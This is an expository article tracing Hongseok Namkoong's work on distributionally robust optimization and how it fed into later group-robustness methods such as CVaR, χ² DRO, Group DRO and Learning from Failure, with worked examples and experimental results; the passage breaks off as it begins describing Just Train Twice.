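# How Hongseok Namkoong's work on distributionally robust optimization shaped research on group robustness

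## Training for the worst case instead of the average, 2016–2018

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is a way of training a statistical model for the worst plausible version of its data. Standard training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training examples, where loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. DRO instead uses a set of data distributions, called the uncertainty set, and picks the model with the lowest worst-case expected loss over that set. The idea comes from operations research, where the uncertain quantity might be next season's demand for a product. In machine learning, much of the interest in DRO concerns groups, because a dataset mixes many kinds of people or cases, and a model with a low average loss can still do badly on some of them.

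Hongseok Namkoong worked on DRO as a doctoral student at Stanford University under John Duchi and Peter Glynn. He finished in 2019 and joined Columbia Business School as an assistant professor in 2020. His curriculum vitae (Namkoong, 2025) lists three prizes for papers from his Stanford years. Two came from leading machine learning conferences, best paper at NeurIPS 2017 and runner-up at ICML 2018. The third was the 2018 best student paper prize from the Applied Probability Society of INFORMS, a professional association for operations research.

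### How an average hides a minority

A group that makes up 5 percent of the examples gets 5 percent of the weight in the average. ERM will therefore produce a model with a large loss on that group if small gains across the other 95 percent outweigh it. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point to speech recognizers that fail people with minority accents, and to face recognition and video captioning systems whose accuracy varies with race, gender or age.

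If the developer knows who belongs to which group, there are direct remedies, such as measuring each group's loss and training to reduce the highest. But often nobody has recorded the groups, or nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. DRO is attractive in this setting because it needs no group labels. The developer only has to decide how far the data distribution might plausibly shift.

### Uncertainty set, divergence, radius

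Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ(θ; X) for its loss on an example X, and P for the training distribution. ERM minimizes the expected loss E_P[ℓ(θ; X)]. DRO minimizes

max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X)],

where U is the uncertainty set. If U contains only P, this is ERM again. If U contains every possible reweighting of the examples, the objective is the single largest loss in the data, and one mislabeled example can dictate the model. The useful cases lie in between.

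Namkoong's papers mostly draw the boundary with an f-divergence. Let L(x) be the probability ratio, the probability of x under Q divided by its probability under P. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and define

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)].

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as the ratios move away from 1. The uncertainty set is then every Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ r, and r is the radius. With f(t) = (t − 1)² this gives the χ²-divergence, E[(L − 1)²], which does most of the work in what follows. (Several of the papers put a factor of ½ in front, which halves every radius; the formulas here leave it out.)

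Because L is a ratio to P, the worst-case distribution can only make existing kinds of example more or less common, so it cannot contain an example that P never produces. This is a restriction, but it suits the problem of minorities, whose examples are already in the data, though rare.

These methods predate Namkoong's work. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues had already built uncertainty sets from these divergences in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities* (2013). They showed that such sets arise naturally as confidence sets for unknown probabilities, and that the resulting robust problem is tractable for most of the usual divergences. They applied the approach to an asset pricing problem and to a newsvendor's decision about how much stock to order.

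### Two uses for one radius

What the Stanford papers added first was statistics. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, let the radius shrink with the sample size n, as r/n, and asked what the worst case then measures. The answer is the average plus a penalty for variance:

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + √(r · Var(ℓ) / n).

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each example i has weight 1/n + uᵢ, where the uᵢ sum to zero and, under the χ² limit, their squares sum to at most r/n². The worst-case loss exceeds the average by the sum of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − average), which the inequality bounds by √(r · Var(ℓ)/n). The worst case reaches this bound when each uᵢ is proportional to ℓᵢ − average, provided that no weight has to go negative.

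If r is set to the right quantile of a χ² distribution, the smallest attainable worst-case loss is an upper confidence bound on the best loss achievable on the true distribution. The bound's coverage approaches the chosen confidence level as the sample size n grows. Duchi and colleagues credit Ben-Tal's group with this robust formulation for distributions on finitely many points, where the earlier result only bounded the coverage. They extended it to general distributions and made the coverage exact in the limit.

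The variance penalty matters for training too. Maurer and Pontil had earlier proposed adding the variance to the objective, but the result is generally non-convex even when the loss is convex, so there was no reliable way to minimize it. In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) used the fact that a maximum of convex functions is convex to get nearly the same penalty in a form that standard solvers can handle. The conference version won the NeurIPS prize. They also gave an example in which the error of the robust method falls roughly as 1/n, while that of ERM falls as 1/√n. In their classification experiments, the method did better on rare classes and slightly worse on common ones, although the theory was not meant to protect rare classes.

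All of this still aims at the training distribution, P. As n grows, the set shrinks toward P and the robust model converges to the ordinary one. In the 2018 paper, Duchi and Namkoong kept the same estimator but held the radius fixed, so the set still contains distributions that differ from P however much data arrives. The model's expected loss on any test distribution Q within that radius is then no higher than the robust objective. This second use is the one relevant to groups.

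### Only the losses above a threshold count

A maximum over infinitely many distributions looks awkward to compute, but for the χ² set it collapses to a search over one number. The constraint E[(L − 1)²] ≤ r is the same as E[L²] ≤ 1 + r, since L averages to 1. Pick any threshold η. Then

E[Lℓ] = η + E[L(ℓ − η)] ≤ η + E[L(ℓ − η)₊] ≤ η + √(1 + r) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²],

where (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The first inequality holds because L is never negative, the second by Cauchy–Schwarz. Every η gives a valid upper bound, and the lowest of these bounds is exactly the worst-case loss:

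worst-case loss = min over η of { √(1 + r) · √E[(ℓ − η)₊²] + η }.

This is the dual form. Ben-Tal's group and Alexander Shapiro had derived general versions, and Duchi and Namkoong simplified it for a family of divergences that includes χ². Examples with a loss below the best η contribute nothing, and those above it count by the square of the excess, so protecting against shifted data is the same objective as focusing on the hardest examples.

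A different limit on L gives the version that is easiest to read in terms of groups. Suppose the ratio may never exceed 1/α. A group that makes up a share α of the data satisfies this, because P is α parts that group and 1 − α parts everyone else. Conversely, any Q with L ≤ 1/α is a piece of P with share at least α. The worst case over this set is therefore the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of share α, whoever its members are. It equals the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a standard measure of financial risk:

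CVaR at α = min over η of { (1/α) · E[(ℓ − η)₊] + η }.

A χ² set of radius 1/α − 1 also contains every group of share α. For such a group, L never exceeds 1/α, so E[L²] is at most 1/α and the χ² divergence, E[L²] − 1, is at most 1/α − 1.

Take 100 examples, 90 with a loss of 0.2 and 10 with a loss of 2.0. The average is 0.38. At α = 0.1 the worst subpopulation is exactly the hard ten, and CVaR is 2.0. At α = 0.2 it has to include ten easy examples as well, and CVaR falls to 1.1. The χ² sets can be worked out for the same data:

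| Uncertainty set | Share of weight on the hard ten | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution only (ERM) | 10% | 0.38 |
| χ², shrinking radius 2.71/n with n = 100 | 15% | 0.47 |
| CVaR, α = 0.2 | 50% | 1.10 |
| χ², fixed radius 4 (covers any group of share 0.2) | 70% | 1.46 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100% | 2.00 |
| χ², fixed radius 9 (covers any group of share 0.1) | 100% | 2.00 |

The second row uses the radius for a 95 percent upper confidence bound. It barely changes the weights, and with 10,000 examples in the same proportions, the hard tenth would get 10.5 percent of the weight. In the row for radius 4, the set contains every group of share 0.2, but it also contains other distributions, so the worst-case loss is 1.46, while the worst group of that share has a loss of only 1.10.

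Duchi and Namkoong fully worked out one stylized case of learning without group labels. Several populations are each scattered around their own center, and the task is to choose one point close to all of them. ERM returns the average of the centers, weighted by population size. As α goes to zero, the CVaR solution moves to the point that minimizes the distance to the farthest center. Someone who knew the groups and wanted to protect the worst-off one would choose the same point.

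### The 2016 algorithm

Large-scale machine learning relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the model using one or a few examples at a time. SGD suits ERM because the ERM objective is a plain average, whereas the robust objective weights each example according to the losses of all the others. In its general form, the dual of the robust objective is an average again, but it divides the losses by a second variable, and the variance of the gradients explodes as that variable approaches zero. In their 2016 paper *Stochastic Gradient Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization with f-divergences*, Namkoong and Duchi reported that SGD on this dual failed throughout extensive simulations, which they left out of the paper.

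Their alternative treats training as a game between two players. One controls the model and tries to lower the weighted loss. The other controls the weights on the n training examples and tries to raise it, within the uncertainty set. Each round goes as follows:

1. Draw one example at random, with probabilities given by the current weights.
2. Compute its loss and divide by its weight. This one number, with zeros for all other examples, is an unbiased estimate of the full list of losses.
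3. Raise that example's weight according to the estimate, then move the weights back to the nearest point inside the uncertainty set.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the model, using the same example.

Hard examples gain weight, so the method samples them more often. The division in step 2 can produce very large values when a weight is tiny, so for χ² the method keeps every weight above a small floor. Step 3 could be slow, because moving back into the set can change all n weights. Namkoong and Duchi stored the weights in a balanced search tree whose nodes carry running sums, which reduces the time per round to the order of log n. The method needs a comparable number of rounds to SGD on the plain average to reach a given accuracy.

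On a Reuters news archive with 723,969 training documents, the algorithm quickly came within about 2 percent of the best objective value. Gradient descent over the full dataset was slower but reached a lower objective value. The guarantees require convex losses, so they do not cover neural networks, and the experiments used linear classifiers.

### What the protection costs

Holding the radius fixed can require more data, and Duchi and Namkoong calculated how much more. They used divergences for which f(t) grows like tᵏ, with χ² as the case k = 2. A smaller k penalizes large ratios less, so the set is larger and the protection broader. The gap between the learned model's robust loss and the best possible one shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−1/m), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the larger of 2 and k/(k − 1). This rate is the familiar n^(−1/2) for k = 2 and n^(−1/3) for k = 1.5,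 so halving the gap takes about four times as much data in the first case and about eight times as much in the second.

They also proved matching lower bounds, so no estimator can improve on the slower rate across all distributions. The rate is slower because of rare events. Suppose the loss is zero except for one large value that occurs with probability p. Up to a constant, the worst-case distribution can raise that probability to p^(1/2) when k = 2 and to p^(1/3) when k = 1.5. If p is 1/n, more than a third of samples of size n will miss the event entirely, and a learner with such a sample cannot detect the term of size n^(−1/3) that the event adds to its objective when k = 1.5. These rates are for the least favorable distributions, but on smooth, well-behaved problems the estimated parameters still converge at the usual n^(−1/2).

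In one experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on handwritten images, replacing up to 10 percent of them with typewritten ones without labeling which were which. With 1.67 percent typewritten images, ERM misclassified 5.07 percent of typewritten test digits and the robust model misclassified 3.82 percent. For the digit 9, which was hard, the error fell from 9.35 to 4.13 percent. Accuracy on handwritten digits dropped by at most 0.2 points. When the training set held no typewritten digits, the gains were small and uneven, which is about what one would expect, since the method can only reweight examples in the training set. The error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6 to 38.4 percent.

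A second test, on photographs of 120 dog breeds, is harder to interpret. It measured how often the correct breed was among the model's top five guesses. With robust training, this rose from 3 to 17 percent on the hardest breed, but also from 28 to 38 percent overall. Simply trading average performance for the worst case would have lowered the overall figure, so Duchi and Namkoong suspected that the robust objective was also acting as ordinary regularization. They offered two rules of thumb for choosing the divergence and the radius; one was to check the model on held-out groups formed by sorting the examples by outcome. They said that how to choose them in general was still an open question.

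### Fairness without demographics

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang, 2018) applied the fixed radius to a social problem. The paper, which Namkoong co-wrote, states that it builds on his formulation with Duchi and Glynn.

Their model assumes that badly served users leave. Each group's size in the next round is its current size times a retention rate, which falls as the group's loss rises, plus a fixed number of newcomers. The company then retrains on the users who remain. A group that shrinks gets less weight in the average, so its loss rises and it shrinks further. This can happen even when the classifier serves both groups well at first. In one simulation, two groups began with 1,000 users each, and ERM initially found a classifier that served both well. Then random fluctuations left one group slightly smaller, and after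 500 rounds that group had almost disappeared from the data. With DRO in place of ERM, the minority's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

The argument for DRO is that if every group makes up at least a share α of the data, then every group lies inside a large enough χ² set, and the robust loss is an upper bound on each group's loss. The developer needs only a lower limit on the smallest group's share, not group labels or the number of groups. The later Group DRO instead takes its worst case over groups named in advance. Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at (1/α − 1)², but for a minority group a radius of 1/α − 1 is enough. At α = 0.2, their radius is 16 and the smaller one is 4. On the hundred examples above, radius 16 gives a worst case of 2.0 and radius 4 gives 1.46, while the true worst group loss is 1.10. Both bounds are valid, but training against a looser bound makes the model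 overcautious.

Hashimoto and colleagues made training simpler than in 2016 by fixing the threshold η in advance and tuning it as a hyperparameter. Ordinary SGD can then minimize the average of (ℓ − η)₊², including for neural networks.

For their test with people, they built a text autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English, the minority, and Standard-American English. They trained simple word-pair models on 366,361 tweets in five mixtures, once with ERM and once with DRO. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then retyped tweets from one of the two groups with the system's help and said how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it, giving 1,000 responses in total. With DRO, median satisfaction for the minority rose from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, while both fell slightly for the majority.

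The study is decent evidence that the robust model worked better for the minority text, but no workers actually left. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the feedback loop by feeding the survey answers into their model of retention. They also assigned workers to groups by the tweets they had to copy, so the workers did not necessarily speak that dialect.

Hashimoto and colleagues called the method unsuitable for high-stakes fairness decisions, such as those about loans, criminality and admissions. The "minority" that DRO protects is whichever examples have high loss, and these may not match any group that has suffered discrimination. If one group has low average loss but a few examples with very high loss, DRO can focus on those examples instead of the group that needs protection.

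High loss can also mean bad data. DRO gives outliers more weight, whereas classical robust statistics discards them. DRO therefore upweights corrupted labels and examples planted by an adversary just as it would a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any algorithm could protect unknown groups and resist outliers at the same time.

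## From unknown subpopulations to named groups, 2018–2020

The main objection to DRO with an f-divergence is that its uncertainty set is too large. The set contains the neglected groups a developer has in mind, but also every other reweighting of the examples within the radius. Some of these put most of their weight on noise, and training against them doesn't help any real group.

### When the worst case adds nothing

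Hu, Niu and colleagues made the objection precise for classification in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), which appeared at the ICML conference in 2018. If the error rate is the measure of a classifier, each example has a loss of either 0 or 1. The worst-case distribution moves weight from the correct examples to the errors, and the amount it can move depends only on how many errors there are. For a χ² set of radius r, a classifier with error rate e has a worst-case error of

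e + √(r · e(1 − e)),

with a ceiling of 1. At radius 4, an error rate of 5 percent gives a worst case of 49 percent, and an error rate of 10 percent gives 70 percent. Below the ceiling, the worst case always rises with the ordinary error rate, so both measures rank classifiers in the same order. It makes no difference whose examples the classifier gets wrong. One that fails on an entire minority of 10 percent scores the same as one that spreads as many errors evenly over everybody.

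Hu and colleagues also analyzed the smoother losses, such as cross-entropy, that developers use in practice. With an unlimited model class and full knowledge of the training distribution, robust training still has a solution that classifies every input as the ordinary optimal classifier does. With finite data and two classes, any model that robust training can converge to is one that ERM can also converge to with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to badly misclassified examples. They concluded that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification, because it makes the model more sensitive to outliers without making its error rate robust.

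These theorems do not rule out gains for a particular group. A model of limited capacity has to make some errors to avoid others, and a steeper loss changes that balance. Duchi and Namkoong's digit classifiers made fewer errors on the rare typewritten digits, but a guarantee about the worst-case loss does not imply such gains. The objection also does not apply to the shrinking radius, since Hu and colleagues were concerned with a real change between training and deployment.

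The hundred examples from the previous section also show how corrupted labels can take weight away from a minority. Suppose that 10 of the 90 majority examples are mislabeled and have a loss of 3.0. The other 80 still have a loss of 0.2, and the 10 minority examples a loss of 2.0. The majority's mean loss is then about 0.51, far below the minority's. Yet CVaR at α = 0.1 is 3.0, and the worst subpopulation consists of the ten mislabeled examples. The minority gets no weight, whereas ERM would give it 10 percent. CVaR is still a valid upper bound on the minority's loss, but lowering it means training the model to reproduce wrong labels. At α = 0.2, the minority and the mislabeled examples each get half the weight.

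### Letting only the inputs shift

Namkoong himself worked on one of the replies. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, which they had circulated as a draft in 2019, let the distribution of the inputs X change but hold fixed how the label depends on them. The worst case can then make some kinds of input more common, but it cannot single out the examples of that kind that happen to have bad labels. The objective is CVaR with each example's loss replaced by the expected loss at its input:

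min over η of { (1/α) · E[(E[ℓ | X] − η)₊] + η }.

If every majority input in the example has the same one-in-nine chance of a wrong label, each has an expected loss of 0.51. The minority inputs, with a loss of 2.0, are then the worst tenth of all inputs.

E[ℓ | X] is hard to estimate because it averages over many labels for the same input, and most datasets have only one label per input. If several people label each input, averaging the losses over their labels estimates it directly. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume smoothness: the expected loss at two inputs differs by at most L times the distance between them. Neighboring examples can then substitute for repeated labels. The estimator shifts loss between examples, with a penalty that grows with distance, and counts only what remains above η. This mostly removes an isolated high loss among low-loss neighbors but keeps a whole region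 of high losses. As L grows, the estimator smooths less and the method approaches DRO over inputs and labels jointly.

The guarantee weakens when inputs have many dimensions, because neighbors are far apart. With n examples and d dimensions, the error bound shrinks at best as n^(−1/(d+1)). For d = 10, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as much data. In simulations with 50 dimensions and more than 1,000 examples, however, the input-only method had a lower worst-case loss than both ERM and joint DRO.

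One test on real data used COMPAS, a dataset of convicts' records, to predict who would commit another crime. Duchi and colleagues trained linear classifiers with α = 0.4 and measured the error on the worse-off group in each of seven demographic splits, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. On the split between Black and non-Black people, ERM had an error of 37.7 percent. Joint DRO raised it by 5.2 points in its CVaR form and by 9.7 points in a form closer to the χ² set. The input-only method lowered it by 1.4 points with L = 0.001. Across all seven splits, its effect at that setting ranged from a reduction of 2.6 points to an increase of 0.4.

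The gain over ERM is therefore small. Joint DRO failed much more clearly, since its average error was higher than ERM's on every split, as one would expect from the analysis by Hu and colleagues, which the paper cites.

The method also requires that there be no Y|X shift, meaning no change in how the label depends on the inputs. Duchi and colleagues gave recidivism as a case where this is doubtful, because income and location affect reoffending, vary between groups and are missing from the data. They derived a version that tolerates a limited amount of such confounding, but the more confounding it allows for, the closer it comes to joint DRO and the more pessimistic it becomes.

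### Naming the groups in advance

The other response was to have the developer specify which groups matter. Hu and colleagues proposed grouping the training examples by class, subcategory, or time and place of collection, and assuming that only the proportions of these groups change. The worst case can then reweight only whole groups. If radius 4 is applied to the group proportions in the earlier example of two classifiers with 10 percent error, the one that fails on the minority still has a worst-case error of 70 percent, but the one with evenly spread errors has a worst-case error of only 10 percent.

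For moderate radii, this worst case equals the overall error plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the error across groups. Hu and colleagues credited Namkoong and Duchi's work on variance regularization with inspiring this formulation. On a letter recognition task with groups defined by class, their method cut the worst-case error over class proportions from 36.6 percent under ERM to 22.5 percent, but raised overall error from 14.3 to 19.3 percent. Ordinary f-divergence DRO cut the worst-case error only to 34.7 percent.

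Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) found the same pessimism with text in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling*. A language model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 32 on such reviews. When reviews made up only 10 percent of the training data and news the rest, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. Training with CVaR over individual sentences gave perplexities above 80, because CVaR focuses on the sentences that are hardest to predict, and these are often garbled ones that no real test set would consist of.

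Their alternative, topic CVaR, automatically clusters the sentences into ten topics and takes the worst case over topic proportions. It also subtracts an estimate of how hard each topic is to predict. Without this correction, training concentrated almost entirely on news, which is harder to predict than reviews even for a good model. The full method lowered perplexity on the reviews by 5.5 points in the 10 percent mixture. It also lowered perplexity by about 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

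Oren and colleagues borrowed their general approach, protecting subpopulations, from Duchi and Namkoong and from the 2018 fairness paper, and credited Hu and colleagues with introducing class labels as structure. The 2016 algorithm does not handle a worst case over averages within topics, so they wrote a new one that gives the maximum allowed weight to the topics with the highest running average loss.

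### How Group DRO works

Three of the four people behind topic CVaR, Shiori Sagawa, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Percy Liang, then joined with Pang Wei Koh to apply the idea to large neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, were concerned with spurious correlations: links between a feature and the label that hold for most training examples but fail in some groups. Their method, Group DRO, uses groups that the developer names in advance, and its uncertainty set is all mixtures of them. If P₁, …, Pₘ are the distributions of the m groups, the objective is to minimize

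max over q of Σ q_g · E_{P_g}[ℓ] = max over g of E_{P_g}[ℓ],

where the weights q_g are nonnegative and sum to 1. The two sides are equal because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. The worst mixture is therefore just the worst group.

In the example with wrong labels, the objective is 2.0, the minority's mean loss. The mislabeled examples affect only the majority's mean loss, which is 0.51. There is also no α or radius to choose, so a group can receive all the weight no matter how rare it is. The drawback is that every training example needs a group label, although the finished model makes predictions without them.

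Training alternates between the group weights and the model:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q · ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on the example and η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the weight of the group.

Suppose the majority and the minority both start with a weight of 0.5, η_q is 0.1, and the first example comes from the minority with a loss of 2.0. The minority's weight becomes 0.5 · e^0.2 ≈ 0.611, and rescaling gives the minority 0.55 and the majority 0.45. If the next example comes from the majority with a loss of 0.2, the minority's weight falls to 0.545. Over many rounds, the groups' average losses matter more than any single draw. After ten draws from each group at mean losses of 2.0 and 0.51, and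 with no change in the model, the minority would have about 82 percent of the weight. As the model improves on the minority, this growth slows.

The 2016 algorithm by Namkoong and Duchi has the same two players, but it weights single examples instead of groups. With a handful of groups, a simple rescaling updates the weights, and Sagawa and colleagues found that training took less than 5 percent longer than with ordinary SGD. The weights move gradually instead of jumping to the worst groups as they do in topic CVaR, which made training more stable and allowed a proof that the error falls as 1/√T after T rounds. Like the 2016 proof, this one does not cover neural networks.

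### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. They made the dataset for one of them, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, the background matched the type of bird 95 percent of the time.

| Task | Prediction | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
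| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words, which are common in contradictions | 206,175 | 1,521 pairs where the sentence follows and has a negation word |

The measure was worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Each cell below gives the test result for ERM and then for Group DRO, in percent.

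| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regularization, to convergence | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | No benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With standard settings, Group DRO made little difference on two of the three tasks. These networks are large enough to fit nearly every training example. If the loss is zero on every example, it is also zero for every group and every mixture of groups, so ERM already minimizes the Group DRO objective. The low test accuracy comes from poor generalization. The ERM model for Waterbirds classified every training example correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60 percent of the worst group in the test set.

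A strong penalty or early stopping keeps the network from fitting every training example, so the objective determines which errors remain. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM correctly classified only 35.7 percent of the worst group's training examples, while Group DRO correctly classified 97.5 percent. Because regularization also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, Group DRO kept most of that advantage on the test set.

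Waterbirds is a partial exception to this explanation. Under standard settings, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0 to 76.9 percent, although both models had perfect training accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly in this regime, which is inconsistent with the 16.9-point gain they report. A model with perfect accuracy can still have nonzero loss, and two networks that fit the same data can generalize differently, so the group weights used during training may matter even when the final objectives are nearly the same.

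Even with strong regularization, models generalized worse on small groups. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This makes training focus more on small groups, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 percent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 percent on CelebA.

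Anyone who has group labels could also just sample every group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues compared this simple upweighting with the other methods after tuning all of them for worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, using the labels to upweight groups accounts for more than 85 percent of the improvement over ERM, and the worst-case objective adds another 3 to 6 points. MultiNLI provides stronger evidence for DRO, because upweighting did slightly worse than ERM there while Group DRO gained 11 points. Equal sampling fixes the weights in advance, while Group DRO adjusts them to each group's size and difficulty. Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on Waterbirds, 2.0 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

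The tuning relied on validation data with group labels, and the Waterbirds validation set had far more examples of the rare combinations than a random sample would. Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning would be noisier in practice. They also tried imperfect groups on CelebA, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Training with these groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.9 percent over the original four groups, compared with 86.7 percent for the correct groups and 37.8 percent for ERM.

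### Where Group DRO came from

Group DRO draws on Namkoong's work most directly in its algorithm. Sagawa and colleagues describe theirs as "extending existing minimax algorithms for DRO" and cite work by Namkoong and Duchi and by Oren and colleagues. Sagawa's coauthors Hashimoto and Liang had also written the 2018 fairness paper with Namkoong. Group DRO did not adopt that paper's method, SGD on the dual form, because it is hard to get an unbiased gradient from a few examples when the threshold applies to a group's average loss. In their acknowledgements, Sagawa and colleagues thank Namkoong and Duchi for discussions.

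In Group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues reject the divergence ball around the training distribution and instead consider the worst case over named groups, an approach they credit to Hu and colleagues and Oren and colleagues. They argue that a divergence ball can lead to models optimized for implausible distributions, citing the 2019 draft by Duchi and colleagues. The criticism of the earlier uncertainty sets therefore reached them partly through Namkoong's own work.

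The idea of protecting the worst group predates these papers. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, looked for the linear model that explains the most variance in the group where it explains the least. The groups can be known or unknown. They forecast the euro–dollar exchange rate from minute-by-minute prices, dividing the training period into three consecutive blocks and treating each as a group. Ordinary least squares did very well early in the training period and much worse on later data, while the maximin model performed more evenly. Because explained variance measures improvement over a constant prediction, a group does not dominate merely because it is noisy. Oren and colleagues correct for hard topics for a similar reason but do not cite this work. Sagawa and colleagues cite it as a related method for settings without the generalization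 problem they found in neural networks.

*Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) reached nearly the same objective from a different problem. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train one shared model while each keeps its own data. The usual average loss favors the devices that supply the most data, so Mohri and colleagues minimized the loss on the worst mixture of the devices' distributions. They also proposed using protected categories of people in place of devices, which gives the worst-group objective exactly.

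Mohri and colleagues' paper came out in February 2019, nine months before Group DRO, and included a stochastic algorithm with a convergence proof for convex losses. Sagawa and colleagues do not cite it and write that earlier stochastic algorithms for group DRO had no convergence guarantees. These algorithms also share a mathematical source outside Namkoong's work, the research of Arkadi Nemirovski. Namkoong and Duchi built on a method for two-player games that he and his coauthors published in 2009, and Sagawa and colleagues' convergence proof applies a theorem from the same paper. Mohri and colleagues simplified an algorithm from a later paper that Nemirovski co-wrote.

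## Protecting groups without training labels, from 2020

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive. To train a filter for toxic comments, for example, someone would have to tag each comment with every race, religion or gender it mentions. From 2020, researchers returned to the problem of protecting unlabeled groups, which Namkoong and his coauthors had worked on. CVaR and χ² DRO were natural candidates, but they were still slow to train on large datasets.

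### Making CVaR and χ² DRO practical

The 2016 algorithm by Namkoong and Duchi stores a weight for every training example. Its speed guarantee is the best possible when the radius shrinks with the sample size. Protecting groups requires a large fixed radius, for which the guarantee is worse than that for computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step.

In *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020) replaced the stored weights with worst-case weights computed within each small random batch. They then use these weights to take a gradient step. For CVaR at α = 0.1 and a batch of 50, this means averaging the gradients of the five examples with the highest loss.

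The worst-case loss within a batch is lower on average than the worst-case loss over all the data, because some batches contain few hard examples. For the earlier hundred examples, ten of them hard, CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2.0, but its average over random batches is 1.37 for batches of 10, 1.70 for batches of 50 and 1.90 for batches of 500. Levy and colleagues proved that for CVaR this gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the batch size. For convex losses, the number of gradients needed for a given accuracy then doesn't depend on the size of the dataset or the number of parameters.

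They repeated Duchi and Namkoong's experiment with handwritten and typed digits and ran a second one on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. In both, they trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network. To get within 2 percent of the best objective value, the full-dataset method needed 9 to 16 times as much computation on the digits and 27 to 36 times as much on ImageNet.

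The benefits for groups were more modest. On the digits, DRO cut the worst group's loss by 17.5 to 27 percent compared with ERM, but that group's accuracy rose only slightly. This fits Hu and colleagues' objection that a robust loss need not produce a robust error rate. On the ten worst ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1.

Duchi is one of the paper's four authors, and the acknowledgements thank Namkoong for discussions and insights.

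### Learning from Failure

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) started from how neural networks learn rather than from a worst case. They colored handwritten digits so that 99 percent of the training images of each digit had the same color. A network trained on these images read only 50 percent of digits correctly when color and digit were unrelated, compared with 96 percent for a network trained on unbiased data. When the task was to name the color instead, the same correlation barely reduced accuracy. They concluded that a spurious feature hurts only if it is easier to learn than the real one, because the network then learns it first.

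Their method trains two networks side by side. The first is biased on purpose: its loss function favors examples that it already gets right with confidence, and these tend to fit the spurious pattern. The second network gives each example the weight

ℓ_B / (ℓ_B + ℓ_D),

where ℓ_B is the biased network's loss on that example and ℓ_D is the second network's own loss. If an image fits the pattern, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3, its weight is 0.25. If it breaks the pattern, with losses of 3.0 and 1.0, its weight is 0.75.

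This raised accuracy on the colored digits from 50 to 74 percent. Accuracy stayed at 50 percent when the first network was an ordinary one, because an ordinary network also learns part of the real task. On CelebA, accuracy on the images that break the link between gender and hair color rose from 52.5 to 81.2 percent, close to the 83.4 percent of Group DRO, which was trained with the group labels. Nam and colleagues use Group DRO as a comparison but cite none of Namkoong's papers.

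### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, also used one model's failures to train another, but ran the two in sequence. Their method, JTT, has four steps:

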